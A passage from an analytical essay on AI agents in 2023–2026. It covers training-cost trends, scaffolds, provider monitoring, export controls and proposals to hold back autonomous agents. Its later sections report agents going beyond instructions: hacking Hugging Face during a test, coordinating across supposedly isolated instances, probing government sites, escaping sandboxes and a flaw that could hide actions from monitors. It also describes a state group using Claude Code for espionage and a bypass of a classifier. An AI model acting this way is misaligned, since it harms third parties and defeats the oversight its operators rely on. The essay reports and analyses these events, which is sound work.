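How long restraint by a few could last therefore depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then a cost of 100 million dollars falls to 1 million after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

years. Published estimates of $r$ run from about 3 to about 60, with very different results:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to reach 1 million dollars |
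|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33 million | 11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 17 million | 2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 million | 390,000 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 million | 28,000 | 1.1 years |

These times don't account for the falling price of computing. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, as it roughly has, the slowest case shortens from 4.2 years to 3.2, and the fastest barely changes.

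The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

The sixfold figure is from December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score $C$. They assumed that

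$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, since the members of a family share a training recipe. This gave $k = 0.168$. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. But $k$ rests on only 12 models. The newest of the three families gives a 20-fold fall by itself and the middle one a fourfold fall, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50.

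The highest estimate came in the same month from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) picks a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and measures how fast the required compute falls. The median across several levels is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

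Ho and colleagues and MIRI disagree partly because they measured different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much better algorithms help at the frontier, so they left out models they knew to be distilled. MIRI was measuring how cheaply later developers can catch up, so it makes sense to count distillation and training data written by stronger models. The MIRI figure also includes gains from training after the first phase, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

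Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that this overstates progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time they answer. He also thought the method was unreliable, since small changes in the data could produce absurd rates. Despite disagreeing about the method, he and the MIRI author made fairly similar forecasts of how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. Shah forecast about 13 times less, and the MIRI author forecast 20 times less.

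In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million would cost $1 million two years later.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of more efficient training methods. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs about 30 times larger. If other improvements also reduce compute more in larger runs, they help the leaders more than a hobbyist. The history of GPT-2 is consistent with this. In the figures Willison reproduces, the cost of training a model of its quality fell from $43,000 to about $73 in seven years, which is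 about 2.5-fold a year, even counting the savings from cheaper chips.

The catch-up rates apply to followers who can use the leaders' models, and they help explain why open models trailed by only months in 2025–2026. But those rates depend partly on the leaders having gone ahead, so if the leading labs built no agents, the slower estimates would probably be a better guide. In the example, the catch-up rates give about one year and the slower estimates give about four.

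## 2023–2026: agents built by outsiders on closed models, and what usage policies can stop

Outsiders can build an agent by renting a strong model through an API and putting a scaffold around it. They don't have to train their own model, as the developers who matched GPT-2 and GPT-3 had to, or get a leaked copy, as the hobbyists who ran LLaMA had to. How far they get depends on what the provider lets its customers do.

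### How a scaffold works

The programmer of a scaffold writes a prompt that states the goal, lists the actions the program can carry out and fixes a format for requesting one. The program also keeps a record of what has happened so far. It then repeats four steps:

1. It sends the prompt and the record to the model.
2. The model returns a short plan and names one action, with details such as a file name.
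3. The program carries out that action.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again, until the model outputs a request to stop or the program reaches a limit on the number of turns.

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club wants a list of members who have not paid their fees. She gives the scaffold this goal and a folder, and the scaffold lets the model take four actions: list the files, read a file, write a file and finish.

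- Turn 1: the model's plan is to compare members with payments, and it requests a list of files. The scaffold finds two, one of members and one of payments, and adds their names to the record.
- Turn 2: the model requests the members file, and the scaffold pastes in 40 names.
- Turn 3: the model requests the payments file, and the scaffold pastes in 37 payments.
- Turn 4: the model finds three names without a payment and requests a new file that contains them. The folder is read-only, so the scaffold adds an error message to the record.
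- Turn 5: the model requests the same file in a different folder, and the scaffold writes it.
- Turn 6: the model requests to finish, and the program ends.

The treasurer never said that the agent could use another folder. A more cautious scaffold would have made the agent stop after the error and ask her, and whoever writes the scaffold decides whether to build it that way.

The model produced only text here. If the treasurer had pasted in the lists and saved the file by hand, the same model would have been a tool. A provider that wanted to sell only tool-like access would therefore struggle to distinguish between a person repeatedly requesting the next step and a program doing the same, although the program usually sends requests faster.

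### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks two scaffolds had popularized the idea of building agents on such models. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published one of them, Auto-GPT, at the end of that month. A user described the agent's role and gave it up to five goals, and the model returned its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as a web search. By default, the program asked the user to approve each command, but users could turn this off. One user soon set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity.

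BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, was even shorter, at well under 200 lines of code. It kept a list of tasks and used one prompt to carry out the first task, another to propose new tasks based on the result, and a third to reorder the list. The original version only generated text about each task, so it could plan indefinitely without doing much.

Auto-GPT could act, but it often repeated the same searches, lost track of its goal or got stuck in a loop. One reason is the way errors accumulate over many steps. Another is memory. The standard version of GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once. If each turn adds $m$ tokens to the record and the model can read at most $L$, then a run of $n$ turns sends the model

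$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \min(km, L)$$

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per turn, the record is full after eight turns, and the scaffold has to shorten it or leave things out. The agent may then search again for something it has already found. A run of 50 turns sends 372,000 tokens, which cost about 11 dollars at GPT-4's original price of 3 cents per thousand. That was a lot to pay for a task that usually failed.

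The loop has changed little since then, but the models have improved a great deal. Developers now train them to use tools and recover from errors, and many models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. Connecting models to other software has also become easier. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking a model to outside tools. Many customers no longer write a scaffold, because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands for programmers, include one.

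### From reviewing applications to monitoring them

In 2020 and 2021, a developer who wanted to launch an application built on GPT-3 first had to describe it to OpenAI and wait for approval. OpenAI learned each application's purpose in advance, but the reviews took staff time, and developers could change their products afterwards. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021. It ended the reviews in March 2023, on the grounds that its automated monitoring had improved.

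Auto-GPT appeared in the same month. Review would not have suited it anyway, because Richards published code rather than a service. Each user ran that code with their own OpenAI account, so OpenAI had no single application to approve.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow customers to build agents and sell software for building them. Their policies forbid harmful uses, whether a person or a program sends the requests. In September 2025 Anthropic added explicit rules against breaking into computers and networks, because agents had made such misuse more practical. Both companies also forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but some developers have broken this rule by using large numbers of accounts. Both serve only the countries on their lists, which leave out China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half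 owned by companies from unsupported regions. Without this rule, a foreign subsidiary could buy access for its parent.

Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. A request for malware may reveal its purpose, but a question looks the same whether or not its answer will be used to train a rival model. The prompt also doesn't show who owns the customer.

A provider can still see much of what an agent does. Because the scaffold resends the record at every turn, the goal, the available actions, each request and each result normally pass through the provider's servers. The provider also knows how often requests arrive, which network address they come from and who pays for them. It could use this information to reconstruct the whole job in the tennis club's case.

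The provider cannot see the customer's program. It does not know whether the scaffold wrote a file, whether the results sent back are true, whether a person approved a step, or whether another company's model is doing part of the work. If a customer buys access through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller's account.

Monitoring also requires the provider to keep data that customers may not want kept. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company conceded that this requirement hurt it with customers, but said it needed the data to study attempts to get around its safeguards.

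### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented test of enforcement is a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Most of its hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, and its own code mainly connected them to the model.

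Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the attackers supervised it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A human operator then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking and sorting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to copy out.

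Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 from its sustained pattern of activity. Individual requests had not revealed it, because each looked legitimate on its own and the operators had lied about who they were. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the victims and the authorities. By that time the group had broken into a handful of its targets and extracted data from some of them. There was also evidence that it had given other teams lasting access, which banning Claude accounts could not revoke.

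Anthropic did not say when the campaign started, so outsiders cannot work out how long it ran before anyone noticed. The company also sees only the use of its own models, so it could not follow the group after the bans. The attackers ran the scaffold themselves, so they lost the model but kept the rest of their system. To continue, they would have needed another model that was good enough, and even Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

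So enforcement limited the campaign but did not prevent it. The same monitoring may do better against amateurs than against a state-backed group. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Bans are therefore routine, but the catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many such accounts the company missed.

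### Identity checks and trusted access

A ban achieves little if the same person can come back under another name. Suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 1% chance of success, and that each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

If each account has a 17% chance of success, someone who can open ten in turn succeeds with probability $1 - 0.83^{10}$, or about 84%. This example uses invented percentages and assumes the attempts are independent, but it shows why a provider might want to know who its customers are as well as what they type. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API.

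Identity checks also let a provider give different customers different versions of a model. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security professionals who verify their identity fuller use of its models for defensive work. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

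Fable's safeguards rely heavily on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block it if it seems to involve a dangerous task. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers is more likely to unlock a harmless request than a dangerous one. This also means that honest programmers get more refusals.

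Misuse of these models seems to have been rare in their first months. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covers an Anthropic report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from fraud to weapons development, and apart from one case of distillation, none involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable was on sale for only about two of those nine months and the report can only include misuse that Anthropic detected.

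### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It required a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, it said, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

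The shutdown exposed a practical limit of rules about who may use a model. Anthropic could block an account or a country within minutes, but it did not know which of its customers were American citizens. To enforce a citizenship rule without cutting off everyone, a provider has to collect citizenship information in advance.

The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had long told companies, including in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the directive as the first to treat access to a model as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees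 in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same problems and said they could all produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. If the claim is right, the shutdown did very little to keep attackers from doing what the Amazon report described, while Anthropic's customers lost a product for nearly three weeks.

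Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An attacker who can't get Mythos has no equal substitute, at least until another developer builds one. How much it helps to deny someone a model depends on the best alternative they can get, so it helps less as other developers catch up.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the controls, and around 100 organisations regained access to Mythos, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked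 a larger number of harmless coding requests. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so for a few weeks it was helping to decide who could use the strongest hosted models.

### When the customer is a rival

Providers also have to trust the companies that build products on their models. Cursor, a popular coding tool with its own scaffold, had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

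OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. It pointed out that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them before. In the meantime, OpenAI would not supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, its most capable model.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that brought Astra to the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies. If the new protections work, the threat of a cutoff may have secured better terms than OpenAI had before. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stay in a tool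 that many developers use, and its announcement described the protections only in general terms.

Even if the cutoff had gone through, most programmers could still have used the models. Constantin notes that they could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the editor and paid standard prices. OpenAI aimed the threat at SpaceX and had no wish to stop the programmers from running agents.

### What a provider's rules leave open

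Usage policies in general likewise let a provider log what an agent does, make misuse slower and more expensive, and keep its best models from people it does not trust. They do not stop customers from building agents, because the providers want that business. The tennis club's treasurer could let her scaffold make unsupervised payments from the club's account, probably without breaking any rule, though the provider's classifiers would still check the scaffold's requests.

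## 2024–2026: the leading labs build agents themselves

The leading labs built agents themselves rather than leaving this to their customers. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which lets Claude operate software designed for people. A program sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with a click, a cursor movement or some text to type, and the program carries this out and sends a new picture. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advises developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, compared with 7.8% for the next best system. When allowed more steps, Claude completed 22.0%. Google and Microsoft also released early agents before the end of the year,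 according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025).

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which used its own web browser to fill in forms or order groceries. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes this as turning AI "from a passive tool to an active participant". Advocates of tool-like AI had asked developers not to take that step. Operator still handed control to the user for passwords and payment details. OpenAI trained it to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse bank transactions.

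### What the agents could do alone

Ten days after Operator, OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web, reads hundreds of sources and writes a report. It is an agent while it works, because it chooses every search itself, but the user gets only the report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says the company trained the model with RL on difficult browsing tasks, and that the model learned to plan a search, backtrack and change course when it found something unexpected. Auto-GPT had been poor at all of these.

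Coding agents came next. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code, which could change a customer's program, test the changes and upload the result. In May 2025 OpenAI launched Codex, which could work on many programming tasks in parallel. Maginative's *Meet Codex* compares it to a colleague who takes an assignment and comes back later. Each task ran in an isolated environment, but within 18 days of the launch OpenAI was letting users give Codex internet access while it worked, according to a note added to the company's *Introducing Codex* (2025).

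In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, which could use browsers and run terminal commands on a virtual computer. The agent asked users for permission before actions such as purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledges that the agent carried more overall risk than Operator, and says the company would keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

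By 2026 agents were cheaper and ran for longer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the mid-priced Sonnet 5 could work alone at a level that had required larger, more expensive models a few months before. In September OpenAI introduced Dots, an agent that works in the background on tasks such as watching prices or looking for a flat. The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus* reports that OpenAI later opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and that purchases still need the user's confirmation. OpenAI's main consumer agent was therefore still restricted nearly two years after Operator.

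Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the company's claim that it can work independently for hours or days. Put beside earlier claims, this looks like very fast growth:

| Date | Product | Unaided work claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep research | 5 to 30 minutes on a report | OpenAI |
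| February 2025 | Claude Code | Jobs that would take a person 45 minutes or more | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Codex | 1 to 30 minutes per task | Maginative |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hours or days | NDTV Profit |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the 45 minutes for Claude Code is the time a person would have needed, while the 30 minutes for deep research is the time the agent took. The claims come from the companies that sell the products, and none includes a success rate. The most impressive claims for Fable 5.2 also involve many agents working at once. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that, according to Anthropic, 1,000 agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours with very little human help. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language in which a computer can check every step, so agents can find out about each mistake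 immediately, which is possible in few other jobs.

BrowseComp is a narrower, fixed test that asks agents to find obscure information online. ChatGPT agent scored 68.9% on it and deep research 51.5%, although OpenAI wrote the test and reported the scores itself. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers OpenAI's release of 17 November 2026. By OpenAI's figures, the new Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

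### Why the labs moved

Agents are good business partly because they use so many tokens. The 50-turn run that cost an Auto-GPT user about $11 sends the model 372,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, that run would cost about $3 before any discount for repeated text, while a single 1,000-token question would cost less than a cent. OpenAI also pitched Operator to businesses that wanted more visitors to buy something.

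The labs' earnings from agents are harder to determine. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at 16.3 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, but that figure includes everything the company sells.

The labs also wanted agents for their own work. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it called the program "indispensable" to its own team and told customers they were getting the tools it used to build and improve Claude. Anthropic also hoped to learn from how customers used the program. By November 2026, a team of its agents had rewritten one of its important internal services in another programming language. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level on its scale for AI that speeds up AI research.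 A lab that gave up agents would therefore lose customers and slow its work on its next model.

The leading labs were also competing with one another. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI firms as racing to get AI out of the chat box. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, noted that Operator looked very similar to the computer use demo that Anthropic had shown three months earlier. Anthropic also imitated its rivals. Claude Code, released on 24 February 2025, ran on the company's first model to reason at length before answering, a trick that Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, said OpenAI, Google and others had already used. By November 2026 OpenAI was advertising GPT-6.2 Astra as better than the eight-day-old Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison was a little uneven,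 since Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

Launch announcements are advertisements, so they are better evidence of what the labs thought would sell than of what motivated them. Yoshua Bengio, who has talked to people inside the leading companies, thinks competition is so fierce that the companies focus entirely on small improvements to their current approach. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that the companies have the money to try something else but not the mental focus.

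### The case for holding back

While the labs were releasing these products, other researchers argued that the labs should not build fully autonomous agents, or should not build agents at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) took the milder position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program just displays the model's text. At the second, the model chooses which branch of the program runs. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what settings. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next, as in the tennis club's scaffold. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

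Mitchell and colleagues argue that people take on more risk the more control they give up. A model's errors do more damage in an agent that takes many steps. Attackers can also hide instructions where an agent will read them, and get it to send out confidential files. Users who trust the agent too much won't notice. The researchers accept that more autonomous agents are also more helpful, but prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They base this on a review of products and earlier research, and do not measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds.

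Mitchell and colleagues' position would still allow most uses of agents, so it would give customers less reason to go to another developer than a ban on all agents. But coding agents routinely write and run new code, and Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". Codex might not meet that definition as long as its isolated environment contains it.

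Bengio's Scientist AI is the stricter proposal. Developers train ordinary language models to predict what a person would write next, but Bengio wants to train a model to judge how likely statements are to be true. If a forum post claims that a herb cures migraine, an ordinary model learns to continue the post, while the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the herb works. He compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

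A predictor could also check other people's agents. Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, suggests using it to reject dangerous inputs and outputs of agents that nobody fully trusts. For each action $a$ that an agent proposes in a situation $c$, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and a program blocks the action if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, c) > \theta,$$

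where $\theta$ is the highest risk that the operator accepts. That limit has to be very low for an agent that works for days. Suppose it is 0.1% and the agent takes 200 actions, each with exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 18%. A lower limit would reduce this, but it would also block more harmless actions.

The obvious objection is that the market wants agents, and Bengio accepts it. He told Wiblin that he should have explained his plan better, because what the world is "demanding and building" are agents with goals. His answer is to turn the predictor into an agent that keeps the same guarantees. In the simplest version, one asks the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal $G$ and a safety goal $S$, then takes the action that maximizes

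$$P(G \text{ and } S \mid a, c).$$

Suppose an agent's goal is to free up space on a full server. Deleting old logs has a 90% chance of working and a 99% chance of doing no harm, so the chance of both is about 89% if the two are independent. Deleting the backups has a 99% chance of working but only a 30% chance of doing no harm, so the chance of both is about 30%, and the agent deletes the logs instead.

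Bengio and colleagues had already conceded in 2025 that bad actors could build almost the same loop. Whoever controls the program can leave out $S$, and in the example the agent then deletes the backups. Bengio's guarantee is that the AI won't do harm on its own account. He says it won't stop bad people from misusing the AI, or stop someone who wants AI to replace humanity from removing the guardrail, and he looks to international agreements to prevent both. The extension may therefore win over customers who want agents, but it does little about the people the old objection was mostly about.

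According to Wiblin, critics also doubt that the method would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and say it may arrive too late to matter because the frontier moves quickly and is costly to match. The funding gap supports the critics. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, had raised about 35 million dollars, and a full-scale model would cost billions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of 35 million dollars roughly every nine hours. Wiblin also asked why the companies weren't investing in the method if, as Bengio thinks, it might produce more capable AI. Bengio said they didn't really understand it and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

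He answers the criticism that the work comes too late by arguing that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work any faster. A guardrail might be ready in time even if a complete agent is not, because companies could attach it to the agents they already have.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and employed Mitchell and her co-authors when they wrote their paper. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the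 attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Other cases did less damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents gathering information from federal websites that summer. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Another evaluator, Transluce, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Anthropic's agents caused incidents too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the company had set up the tests wrongly.

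The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That count comes from a broad review of past activity, so it may partly reflect how thoroughly OpenAI searched. Other developers may have had similar incidents without finding them.

### The pauses

OpenAI paused training twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached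 the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this.

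OpenAI says the second pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September. Condon places the decision on 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI kept selling agents throughout. It released its GPT-6.1 Sol model on 29 September, according to its list of releases, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents with "ongoing responsibilities" the same day. Training has continued since the pause, though OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

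### If the leaders wanted to stop now

Followers now know that agents work and sell. If the leading labs withdrew theirs, any follower with a good enough model could take over the customers who had built their work around agents. Stopping in 2026 is therefore harder than never starting would have been, and the old worry that less cautious developers will step in applies to any leader that stops or slows down.

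A leading lab's closest followers are the other leading labs. Open-weight developers trail by 3 to 12 months, so an 11-day pause uses up at most about an eighth of the lead over them. But OpenAI answered Fable 5.2 with a rival product in eight days, so a lab that pauses for 11 days could easily lose first place. This may be why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for an industry-wide slowdown, which is what companies that feel trapped in a race should do.

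The incidents also make it harder to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. OpenAI used isolated environments and monitors, and its agents still got out. A lab might reply that it should keep building agents because it at least investigates such failures, while a less careful developer might not notice them. This argument holds only if the lab's agents replace worse ones.

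## 2025: the training recipe for reasoning models becomes public

The leading labs sold agents in 2025 without publishing how they had trained them. OpenAI said it had trained deep research with RL, but did not disclose the algorithm or the data. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already published a recipe for this kind of training on 20 January 2025, three days before OpenAI released Operator, along with the weights of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1.

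R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out long intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It was not an agent, but the same training works on agents if the developer can score what they do.

### What o1 gave away

OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems, with one attempt at each, in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's reasoning training, solved about a tenth. RL had taught o1 to correct its mistakes and change its approach when stuck, and its accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and more time spent on each answer.

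OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the scoring. It also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Its stated reasons included monitoring the unedited text for signs of manipulation and keeping a competitive advantage.

Competitors still learned that the method worked and that spending more on it kept improving the results. The students who matched GPT-2 had benefited from OpenAI's work in the same way. R1 appeared four months after the announcement and scored 79.8% on the same exam, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1. DeepSeek might have developed R1 without o1's example, because it had introduced its RL algorithm in February 2024 and was already using it on mathematics. If so, keeping o1 secret would have delayed R1 very little.

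### The recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the recipe in its simplest form for an experimental version called R1-Zero:

1. Take a pretrained model. DeepSeek used its own DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.
2. Collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
3. Have the model write several answers to each problem. DeepSeek used 16.
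4. Score each answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. DeepSeek added a small rule about format.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the better answers become more likely, then repeat with new problems.

The algorithm for the last step is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

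$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and is right twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If the model had been right seven times, each right answer would get +0.38 and the one wrong answer −2.65. The rarer a success or failure is, the more weight it gets.

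The training program then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If $\rho_i$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the program tries to maximize the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

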